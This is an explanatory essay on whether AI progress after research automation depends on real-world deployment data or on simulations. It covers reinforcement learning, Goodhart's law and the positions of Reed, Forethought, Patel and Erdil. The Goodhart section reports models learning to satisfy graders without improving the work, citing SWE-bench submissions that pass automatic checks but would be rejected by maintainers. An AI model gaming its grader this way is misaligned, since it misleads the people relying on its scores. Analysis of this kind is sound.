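# Whether further AI progress depends on data from real-world deployment or on simulations of the economy

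## The question and the training methods behind it

Developers build today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks on data, and researchers disagree about where the data for further progress must come from. In some fields, getting feedback takes little time or money. A model that writes mathematical proofs or computer code can check its attempts with a proof checker or a test suite thousands of times an hour. There is no such check for a restaurant plan. Whether customers come depends on the street, the cooking and nearby competitors, and the owner gets only one result, after months of trading.

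The difference now matters because AI companies use AI for a growing part of their own research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects that automating this research will lead to systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Sceptics such as Tom Reed, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), reply that a model gets good at what it can practise, and that most practice requires putting AI to work in the economy. Developers are also trying a middle course of rebuilding parts of the economy as software and letting the model practise there.

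### How developers train a current model

Training begins with *pretraining*. The developer gathers a large body of existing text and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, so that it predicts the next word more accurately. For the model Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models. Pretraining gives a model wide knowledge and lets it imitate many kinds of work passably, but it does not measure whether the work succeeds. For example, a model can learn how a business plan reads from thousands of plans that do not record which businesses survived.

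The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. Barber and Denain describe the procedure in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers. The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a code repository. It reads files, edits them and runs programs until it stops, and one complete attempt is called a *rollout*. A *grader* then scores the rollout. The grader may be a program, a person or another model with a marking scheme, and in this example it runs the repository's tests. The training process compares many rollouts of the same task and changes the model's weights to make the actions in the better ones more likely.

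A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes the comparison with simple arithmetic. Each rollout *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, and the method computes its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 2 of 64 rollouts pass the tests and score 1, while the other 62 score 0. The mean is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so each success has an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.2. The update moves the model strongly towards the two successes and slightly away from the failures. If all 64 rollouts fail or all pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

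Reinforcement learning makes a model's occasional successes more frequent, but the first successes have to come from somewhere else, usually from pretraining or from practice on easier tasks. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, built its Composer 2 model by taking an existing model, Kimi K2.5, and pretraining it further on mostly code before starting reinforcement learning. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor also tried this recipe on a smaller model with three different amounts of computing power, and the gains from the extra pretraining carried over into reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning builds on pretraining in this way, it is hard to say how much of a model's skill came from each, though this is only one reason.

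Graders measure different things, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the methods into two families. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training favours answers with high predicted approval. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answer by checking a fact, such as whether the final answer is correct or a test passes. The second family has become the usual way to build reasoning models and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). The restaurant plan fits only the first family. A panel of restaurateurs can choose the plan that looks better to them, though it may not be the better plan.

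### What makes feedback useful

A *training signal* is any information that a training process can use to rank one output above another, such as the pass or fail mark from a test suite. Signals vary in quality, and small design choices matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three ways of scoring answers when training a model with fewer than a billion parameters to use a search tool. The strictest scheme, which rewarded only an exact match with the right answer, did worst in every repetition at equal training length. It did worst even when performance was measured by exact matches. The researchers suspect that partial credit helps because it spreads out the scores within a group of rollouts, and GRPO learns from differences between those scores, but they have not established this.

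A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the ability that someone wants. Passing tests is a proxy for good code, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions pass the tests while only some are well designed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which optimizing for a proxy can reach a point where further optimization stops helping or does damage. This problem is familiar in schools and companies, and reinforcement learning optimizes for proxies automatically, over thousands of attempts.

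*Sample efficiency* is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. Patel gives the example, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that people master unfamiliar video games far faster than current AI systems do. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks outside the training set. The small search model is a modest example. The researchers trained it on one collection of questions and tested it on seven benchmarks, six of which it had never practised on. Its average score rose from 0.092 to between 0.271 and 0.307 at the training length they used for comparison, and to 0.352 in the best run. But all the tests drew on much the same skill, so this gain gives little reason to expect the model to get better at running a restaurant.

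The last term is *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning after release from the work it does. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton imagine an AI language tutor that follows one student for months or years, finds gaps in the student's knowledge and adapts its methods to them. At the time, language models usually carried over little or nothing from one conversation to the next.

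### Three places to find a signal

The cheapest source of training data is existing records, such as books, web pages, code, proofs, and scientific datasets. Developers can copy them and train models on them as often as they like, but they contain only what somebody happened to write down.

The second source is *deployment data*, the records of people and firms using a model for real purposes. These include prompts, the model's actions, users' corrections and results. The most informative part is often the *outcome signal*, evidence that the finished work succeeded or failed, such as whether a customer bought the product, a program's maintainers merged the change, or a patient recovered. This evidence is hard to fake, but it arrives only as fast as the business operates and often belongs to someone other than the AI developer. Collecting it may also require letting the model make mistakes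 that harm real customers.

Simulation avoids those drawbacks. A *simulated environment* is an artificial workplace in which a model acts and a grader scores it. Barber and Denain mention a copy of the Airbnb website, where the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for given dates. The copy can run around the clock, in as many instances as the computers allow. It can also check the answer, because its builders chose the listings and prices. But it can't show whether real guests would have liked the flat. The builders could add guests' reactions, but the model would then learn the builders' opinion of what guests like.

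The sources overlap. Cursor, for example, can turn its users' activity into training tasks, using deployment data to build a simulation. A proof checker is also hard to classify. It runs at the speed of a program, but it doesn't simulate anything, because a proof that passes is a real proof. Mathematics is therefore one of very few occupations in which real outcomes are available as quickly as simulated ones.

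Silver and Sutton's essay is an early general statement of the view that learning must move from human text to a system's own interaction with its surroundings. They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the data that could still improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science, the fields that matter most to them. Their more basic objection is that human text does not contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They also argue that human grading limits what a system can learn. If an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, the system cannot discover a better recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tastes provides what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, one that measures a consequence of the recipe.

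Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This is a strong result for learning from experience rather than text, but it comes from the one field where checking is perfect and automatic. For health, teaching and business, Silver and Sutton suggest possible rewards (heart rate, exam results, profit) but report no results. They also acknowledge that systems trained by trial and error in simulators beat people at Go, chess and StarCraft but failed to progress from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Engineers use the term *sim-to-real gap* for the loss of performance when a model moves from simulation to the real situation.

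Both sides of the dispute can quote Silver and Sutton, whose essay leaves open how much of the new experience has to be real. They want agents to act in the world over long periods, but they also allow a science agent to earn rewards from a materials simulator and propose that agents learn internal models of the world for testing plans. Silver returned to the subject in a WIRED interview in April 2026, and *The Shape of the Ask* includes simulated experience in its account of the interview, alongside action and trial and error.

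### Automated research and fixed outside data

*Research automation* means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought defines the full version as a system that could replace any remote research worker at the leading companies. Such systems would design better AI systems, which would take over the research and design better ones again. Using a simple economic model, Forethought finds that even with a constant supply of computer hardware, progress could plausibly keep accelerating, with dramatically more capable systems appearing within months. Such rapid, self-reinforcing progress from better algorithms alone would be a *software-only intelligence explosion*.

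Forethought's definition holds hardware fixed but does not mention outside data. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, adds the condition that data, other than synthetic data, is also roughly fixed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted. This condition follows from the speed of the scenario. In six months the world produces only six months' worth of sales figures and clinical results, however fast the researchers think. If the loop had to wait for those, it could run no faster than shops and hospitals produced them, and it would be a mistake to call it software-only.

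Data can be "roughly fixed" and still improve, because Forethought counts techniques for obtaining better data as software. Automated researchers could filter old text more cleverly, invent new problems or write simulations, but the supply of new facts from outside would stay fixed. They might also make AI systems need less data. Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in the debate, expects the data inefficiency of current systems to disappear fairly quickly once automated research takes off. Whether it would is an empirical question about sample efficiency and transfer.

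### Three claims about the need for real-world feedback

Participants in this dispute often run three claims together, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another.

The *strong claim* is that broad superhuman ability is impossible without deployment or simulation of the economy. "Broad" has to mean most kinds of skilled work here, because if it meant every kind, a single occupation that could not be mastered without deployment or simulation would make the claim true. A laboratory would refute the claim if it took in no new outside data, built no replicas of workplaces, and still produced a model that beat experts, judged by results, at running shops, negotiating contracts and treating patients. Failures to produce such a model would support the claim but could not prove it. The strongest support would come from a long period of automated research in which the laboratory's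 own measures kept improving while the model's results in work it had not practised stayed flat.

Some outcomes would be hard to classify. For example, a model might leave the laboratory with no practical knowledge of shopkeeping, then learn it in an afternoon of working in a shop. The strong claim would still technically hold, because the model needed the shop to learn, but the claim would no longer be a reason to expect slow progress.

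For that reason the *rate claim*, that deployment and simulation set the pace, needs its own test. It could be true even if the strong claim were false, because progress without outside feedback might be possible but very slow. It could also be false while the strong claim was true, if the necessary data took only a week to collect. The rate claim would gain support if models improved at bookkeeping soon after developers obtained bookkeeping records or built bookkeeping tasks, and hardly at all before, regardless of changes in algorithms and computing power. It would lose support if each new general model improved as much in neglected fields as in those where the developer had added feedback, or if the practice needed for a new skill fell sharply from one generation to the next. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison properly. Anthropic describes its training mix as proprietary, and Barber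 and Denain found that the market for training environments operates largely in secret.

The *local claim* is the most modest, holding that only some domains need feedback from deployment or simulated work. Mathematics and much of programming could go far past human level on internal checks, while progress in management or sales would depend on real-world results. Patel's remark that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor is equally consistent with this claim and with a temporary lag. The split would support the local claim only if it lasted through several generations of models and closed, field by field, where real feedback arrived. If the lagging fields caught up without any feedback of their own, the claim would overstate the need for it. The claim would understate that need if models kept passing tests while working programmers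 kept rejecting their code, because then even the checkable fields would require real-world feedback.

Much depends on whether internal checks are good enough for AI research. If they are, the local claim is compatible with a software-only intelligence explosion, and the automated researchers could then develop models that need far less practice in everything else. If they are not, the loop of AI improving AI stalls early, and the shortage of feedback about shops and hospitals hardly matters.

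## The argument that automated research would lack feedback from the world

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, accepts that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI researchers. Reed doubts that they would then quickly become good at everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, which appeared on 7 May 2026, he predicts that a laboratory cut off from the economy would build systems that look superhuman on its own tests and disappoint outside it. The argument has five steps:

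1. A model cannot become good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data that would let their models practise most tasks.
3. Better sample efficiency would not help, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist at all.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fill the gap. Automated researchers could not tell whether a model had improved at a task they do not understand, and some of the data comes into being only when people buy and sell.
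5. The missing data will therefore come only from deploying AI throughout the economy.

Reed credits earlier versions of the idea to Herbie Bradley, in what he calls a "scattershot series of excellent tweets", and to Dwarkesh Patel, who had written about an intelligence explosion driven by broad deployment. Reed says he wanted to see the view stated clearly enough to absorb.

### Writing about work and records of work

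Reed argues that skill needs practice, and his evidence is that current models have uneven abilities. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and could still lose at tic-tac-toe. Such gaps would be odd if one general ability lay behind all of a model's skills, and Reed thinks they follow the training data. He also points to the business of building training environments. Mechanize, which builds them, says one engineer spends a week on each to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed sees no reason why this piecemeal work should stop mattering once AI does the research. He admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than Mechanize's account suggests, but thinks AI companies would have shown this by now if it did.

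This evidence fairly supports the local claim, since models do seem to gain skill field by field as developers supply practice. But all of it concerns present training methods. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the strongest reply. It argues that although trained networks carry over badly from one field to another, the methods that train them carry over well, so a much better method might need little practice in each new job.

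Reed argues that a model can't practise on what people have already written because text about a task usually differs from a record of someone doing it. For most work, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but seldom a *process trace*, a step-by-step record of the work as it happens. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary without any games. Forethought gives an example from finance, where a developer may have many finished spreadsheet models but no record of how an expert built one.

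Reed's test case is Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about Dominion but is not very good at playing it, because its training favoured advice that looks good over strategies that win. Ege Erdil gave a similar example in April 2025, when talking to Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away*. While playing the video game Pokémon Red, Claude had got stuck in a cave called Mount Moon for 48 hours. Erdil thought that the same model could probably have given a decent answer to a human player who was stuck there, even though its own play did not reflect that knowledge.

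Programming is Reed's main exception, because a model that predicts the next line of a program is also writing the program. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has millions of examples, and Reed says there is no GitHub for raising venture capital or negotiating with the Houthis. A GitHub repository records the changes that programmers saved, but little of the reading, discussion and abandoned attempts behind them. Reed accepts that this record is imperfect, and thinks this is why companies cannot yet hire even superb coding agents outright as software engineers.

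Reed asks how good AI companies' models would be at programming if the companies had all their present talent and computing power, but the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would be very painful and would require tens of billions of hours of human labour to produce the missing material. He says AI companies are already in this "no Internet" world for most other tasks.

Reed's guess is useful mainly for its size. Ten billion hours is five million years of work in one occupation, at 2,000 hours a year. Forethought's plan for a typical job has 1,000 people record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which yields about 300 years of experience, or roughly one fifteen-thousandth of Reed's figure. The figures differ mostly because Reed is estimating what current methods would need, while Forethought assumes a system that learns at least as efficiently as a person.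 The strongest reply to the claim that companies lack the data is therefore that, with such a system, they could collect enough of it in months. Even on Reed's figure, programming skill would be very expensive to produce without an internet but still possible, so the thought experiment supports the rate claim but not the strong one.

### Whether a better learner could get the data

Reed means the step about sample efficiency to apply to any learner, not only to today's models. He doubts that sample efficiency has improved much so far and credits better data for most of the gains. But his main point is that even a learner a thousand times more efficient would gain nothing if it had no relevant data.

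Reed qualifies his claim that the data does not exist by adding "at least not in a form that companies can readily feed" to their models. This qualification describes how companies train models now. Someone might open a restaurant after reading every guide to running one but never working in one. Before opening night, no record exists of how its customers will behave. In the first two weeks, though, the owner sees which dishes come back uneaten, asks why, and changes the menu, and by then has quite a lot of relevant data. The guides are some use too, because they suggest what to look for.

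The arithmetic supports the claim that the data is not available now, but not the argument's next step, that a better learner could not obtain it. The strongest reply is that a good enough learner would gather its own data soon after starting work.

Reed anticipates the reply that automated researchers might invent a nearly perfect method of continual learning, so that their systems could leave the laboratory knowing nothing about most jobs and master them almost at once. He answers that the researchers could not develop such a method, or tell a good one from a bad one, without a varied set of real problems to try it on. He quotes Bradley's advice not to "model AI labs as a black box separate from the world".

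Forethought thinks that digital problems would be varied enough for automated researchers to develop a learning method that works widely. The researchers could develop the method on coding and mathematics, then test it on tasks they had held back, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and awkward government IT systems. They would revise it until it worked on all of these, and add a few real-world tasks as a check. As precedents, Forethought cites AlphaZero, a method that mastered both chess and Go, and the Transformer, a network design that engineers developed for text and later used for images, audio and robot control. Models would have to become far more efficient at learning. Forethought estimates that today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. It is unsure that better training from scratch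 would close this gap, and relies partly on other routes, such as models that learn far more within a single long task.

Reed says that evolution produced human learning by supplying a diverse set of problems. Forethought replies that those problems came from hunting on the savanna, and that the resulting brain can still learn string theory. Humans do show that a learner can master work that played no part in its design. But the savanna was part of the real world, so the example doesn't show that skills learned in software would transfer to the real world, as Forethought's argument requires. AlphaZero is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Erdil told Patel that the approach did not work very well when people tried it on mathematics and other domains.

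### Goodhart's law inside a laboratory

Choosing between learning methods requires measuring them, and the essay's title refers to a problem with measurement called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote, is that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Reed uses the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

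Suppose that automated researchers try thousands of training methods and keep the one with the highest test score. Each score *S* is the sum of a genuine improvement *G* and an error *N*, which covers everything the test rewards by mistake:

*S* = *G* + *N*

Picking the highest score favours methods that are good and also methods whose errors happen to help them. If *G* and *N* are independent, average zero and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the genuine improvement to expect from a method with score *S* is:

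expected *G* = *S* × variance of *G* / (variance of *G* + variance of *N*)

When the two variances are equal, a method that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. The researchers would still make progress, but they would overestimate it by a factor of two. This mild form of Goodhart's law supports the rate claim at most. Reed's scenario requires a more severe form, in which optimizing for scores makes them stop reflecting skill. Models would learn to satisfy the grader without improving the work, so their scores would rise while their ability stayed the same.

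Reed's evidence for a gap between score and skill comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept, even though software is unusually easy to check. Reed then imagines a future model, Claude 8, trying to make its successor better at becoming president of the United States. Claude 8 has only a "Become-POTUS" test to go by and cannot know whether a successor that scores higher would win more votes.

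The SWE-bench result also points to the strongest reply. Asking maintainers about a sample of the work revealed the gap, and checking a sample takes far less real-world data than training does. A laboratory could run a small number of real trials to find out whether its internal scores still reflected real performance. For AI research, it could run those trials in-house because, as Forethought points out, the laboratory is where the work happens. Reed concedes something similar for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company is its own customer.

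Sampling fails for the presidency, though, because the United States elects a president only once every four years and a laboratory cannot run a few hundred trial elections. The objection about measurement is therefore strongest for rare, slow or unrepeatable outcomes. This again supports the local claim, but it divides tasks by how quickly and how often their outcomes can be observed, rather than by whether they involve text or practical work. Repairing bicycles, for example, is practical work, but a laboratory could check the results in an afternoon.

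Reed has a second objection to simulation, which he calls more fundamental and more speculative. It is a version of Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets produce knowledge that nobody had beforehand. It implies that even a perfect simulator could not predict what customers will turn out to want. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and by the fifth minute his plans have almost no predictive value. He expects a superintelligence with no experience outside the data centre to do about as well. The story is a good argument against planning without playing, but a weaker one against a player who can work out by the second round what went wrong. The strongest reply to the market objection is that finding out what customers want takes some contact with customers, but not necessarily deployment across the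 whole economy.

### Rebuilding parts of the economy

Reed concludes that the data must come from deployment, but he adds in the footnotes that AI companies could instead recreate large parts of the economy themselves. Anthropic, for instance, could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed says this "may well be what happens".

He still thinks it would set the pace, for two reasons. First, running factories takes time and a great deal of money, so an intelligence explosion could go no faster than the AI company's dealings with the physical economy. Second, in a point he credits to Bradley, the work itself may change as firms adopt AI. When AI takes over some tasks in an office, the remaining tasks change, so a replica of last year's office would train a model for work that no longer exists. The strongest reply to the conclusion as a whole is that collecting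 data on purpose, from paid volunteers and a few model workplaces, could take much less time than waiting for ordinary firms to adopt AI.

With this exception, Reed shifts from the strong claim to the rate claim, and he has since argued mostly about speed. In July 2026 Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported his answer to a proposal for collecting data at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, by having every employee wear a camera, narrate the job and answer the AI's questions. Reed suspected that it would take months of such recordings to begin, that the first round of training would not work, and that engineers would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Small delays like these could lengthen the process by several years. He also told Transformer that AI research itself depends on skills that people learn only from experience,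 such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters. This goes further than the May essay, which mostly assumed automated research and discussed its consequences.

Forethought also expects delays, but shorter ones. It would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of a software-only intelligence explosion, and it guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year afterwards. Both sides are estimating how long it would take to fix problems that nobody has encountered yet.

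### Patel's version: learning on the job

The phrase "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" comes from Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with the podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did these tasks moderately well on the first day and no better after months. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. No one would learn to play that way, because players improve by hearing the sound and adjusting.

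If developers solved continual learning, however, copies of one model could work in many jobs and pool what they learned. A single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world, and Patel thought it might quickly become a superintelligence without further improvement in algorithms. In June 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does.

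Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes how the pooling might work, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central "hive mind" model, which would combine the lessons in batches. Patel called continual learning the main driver of progress beyond AGI, though with diminishing returns as more agents did the same job. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

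Reed credits Patel with writing about the need for such an explosion, but Patel said only that it might happen even without a software-only one. The two also disagree about what is missing. Patel thought it was a way of learning, and that deployment would make progress very fast once developers had found one, whereas Reed thinks data is missing and that deployment makes progress slow. If a laboratory invented continual learning tomorrow, it would remove Patel's obstacle, but by Reed's account it would still have to get its systems into shops and factories.

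Patel also had a separate argument against leaving the problem to automated researchers. Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. AI companies were also paying to train models in skills that AI research doesn't need, such as making PowerPoint slides, and Patel took this as a sign that they did not expect models to learn on the job soon. This inference is not very strong, because a company that expected models to learn much better in three years would still want to sell models that can make slides in the meantime.

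A reader's comment beneath *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes a stronger objection. The reader argues that automated researchers would not need a child's abilities if they could do five to fifteen years of ordinary research in one to three. Nor would each agent have to learn efficiently, because thousands of agents could notice which skills they lacked, collect data, build training environments and update the shared model. The group might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn a job sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be gathering it. The reader makes an exception for skills like winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The same limit applies to Reed's presidential candidate. By November 2026 Patel had moved closer to this reader's view.

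### Erdil's version: an economy that grows with AI

Erdil and co-authors made a different case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). From 1988 to 2022, American output per hour of work rose by about 1.9 percent a year, and private and public research and development explains only about 0.4 percentage points of that. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The paper therefore concludes that an AI system able to replace both researchers and other workers would create far more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research.

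This claim concerns where AI's value will come from, and it leaves open how AI will become capable of producing it. A model could learn every job inside a laboratory and still produce most of its value in offices and shops. The claim therefore supports Reed only indirectly. If ordinary work pays best, companies have a reason to deploy AI widely, which will generate deployment data as a by-product. This makes deployment likely, but doesn't show that AI needs it to learn.

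Epoch AI gives two further arguments that do concern capability. One is that research jobs require more than reasoning. Epoch AI judged that a medical scientist could do only 6 of 14 typical tasks by abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. It concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research completely. But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic chemicals, while AI researchers work mostly at computers, so the example is weak evidence about the one research job on which a software-only explosion depends.

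The other argument is about inputs that cannot easily replace each other. AI research uses thinking, but also experiments, and experiments need computing power. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for output *Y* from thinking *L* and experiments *K*, if the two carry equal weight, is:

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

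For labour and capital in American manufacturing, Epoch AI cites an estimate of σ = 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.43. If *L* = *K* = 1 at the start, then *Y* = 1. If experiments stay fixed while the amount of thinking grows without limit, the first term shrinks towards zero and *Y* levels off at about 5. A million automated researchers would then raise output at most fivefold. Epoch AI says that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and that there would be no such ceiling if it were 1 or more. The "data" in this argument is mainly the results of the laboratory's own experiments and does not include records from shops or hospitals, so the underlying shortage is of computer chips.

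Erdil does include real-world data in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), arguing that rapid progress requires computing power and data to grow alongside research effort. Simulated researchers in a single data centre cannot bring that about, but a world economy growing much faster because of AI could. Of the earlier versions, this is the closest to Reed's, though Erdil calls for the whole economy to expand and Reed for access to what happens inside it. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize with Erdil, explained the idea to Patel by comparing talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as engines.

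Erdil gave much more evidence about computing power than about data, and called his arguments against a software-only explosion "not very strong". He still saw only about a 10 percent chance that, in the following decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the supply of computing power no more than doubled. If his arguments were wrong, he thought such an explosion was about as likely as not.

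## What real use of AI teaches a model, and how

Reed, Patel and Erdil all expect wide use of AI to supply something that laboratories lack. What it supplies depends on what people record. A model could learn how accountants work from a log of an accountant's clicks, but the log would not include the tax authority's letter that arrives a year later. Deployment data comes in at least six kinds, each with its own delay and typical flaw.

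| Kind of data | What it can teach | Example | Typical delay | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process traces | How people do the work, step by step | An accountant's searches, clicks and abandoned attempts while closing the books | None | Contains detours and bad habits, and often no sign of whether the result was right |
| Corrections and edits | What was wrong, and what the user accepted instead | A programmer rewrites a suggested function | Seconds to hours | The edit may be a quick fix |
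| Expressed preferences | What people like | A thumbs-up, or a request for a shorter answer | Seconds to minutes | People praise flattering answers and give thanks for failed work |
| Outcome signals | Whether the work succeeded | A customer returns the product | Days to years | Many things besides the model's work affect the result |
| Firm-specific context | Local rules and facts | One supplier accepts only paper invoices | None, once the firm gives access | Confidential, and often useless elsewhere |
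| Newly discovered tasks | What people want done that nobody had thought to train | Users of a coding tool start asking it for planning applications | Weeks, while requests add up | People seldom ask for things they expect the model to fail at |

One job can produce several kinds of feedback. Suppose a programmer accepts a suggested function, rewrites half of it the same afternoon, and deletes it a month later because it keeps crashing. The rewrite is a correction, and the crashes are an outcome signal. The crashes are better evidence of the code's quality, but the companies that have described their training loops mostly use reactions like the rewrite, which arrive within hours.

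The last row of the table bears on Reed's argument, since automated researchers in a sealed laboratory might not know which skills their models lacked. But finding out takes little data. A developer that received a few hundred requests for planning applications would learn that people want them, and could then build practice tasks. The laboratory therefore has a reason to stay in contact with users, but it would not have to wait long for the information.

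### Who holds the data

An AI developer normally sees the prompt, the model's actions and whatever the user types next, but it is the customer who sees what happens afterwards. If a solicitor drafts a lease with an AI model, the developer may receive the draft and the requested changes, but the records of any dispute over the lease three years later will be in the law firm's files. To train on outcomes, a developer therefore usually needs the customer's help as well as permission to use the conversation.

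AI companies often train on private users' conversations unless those users opt out. In *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, James (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as services that collect conversations to improve their responses, and explains how to opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the free, Pro and Max plans, including programming sessions in Claude Code. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps new and resumed conversations for five years, and otherwise for 30 days. Wheeler (2025) notes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic had previously trained on conversations only when users switched the setting on. Regulators also set limits. Ten leading developers changed their British data-protection practices, or promised to, after the Information Commissioner's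 Office intervened, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

Anthropic's consumer terms do not apply to its products for companies, governments and schools, or to the API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, but does not train on business or API data by default. Business customers can be wary even of having their data stored. In September 2026, after customers objected, Anthropic dropped a rule that it would keep enterprise users' data for 30 days, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026). The rule did not concern training, but a firm that objects to a month of storage is unlikely to hand over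 its records for training without something in return.

These terms exclude much of the work that Reed says lacks data. A developer can learn a lot from students' essays and hobby projects, but much less from an insurer's claims department. Programming is again an exception, because many programmers work through personal accounts that the consumer terms cover.

A company can avoid the contract problem by recording its own staff. The Chinese technology company Tencent has done this with CodeBuddy, a tool that suggests code as programmers type. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use it each day. The editor sends the surrounding code to the tool about 273 times per person per day, so Tencent can reconstruct how each piece of code was written. In the same way, AI laboratories can record engineers who use the laboratories' models. For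 bookkeeping or nursing, they would have to buy recordings or pay people to make them. A recording of real work also usually contains more confidential material than a copy of a public website.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor has published the most detailed account of a company training a commercial model on its users' reactions. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average:

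0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets a higher reward on average by showing nothing whenever *p* is below 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted the remaining ones 28% more often. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Most of the gain came from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

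Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle in March 2026:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of the model, collecting billions of tokens (word fragments).
2. Programs turn those responses into rewards.
3. The training process uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
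4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own benchmark of real programming work, to check that nothing important has got worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because the training method works best on data from the version of the model it is updating. Older data describes mistakes that the current version may no longer make. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of interactions. Cursor can collect a batch that size in hours because it has many users, and most of them react within an hour of seeing an edit. A company with a few hundred customers would need far longer to collect as much data.

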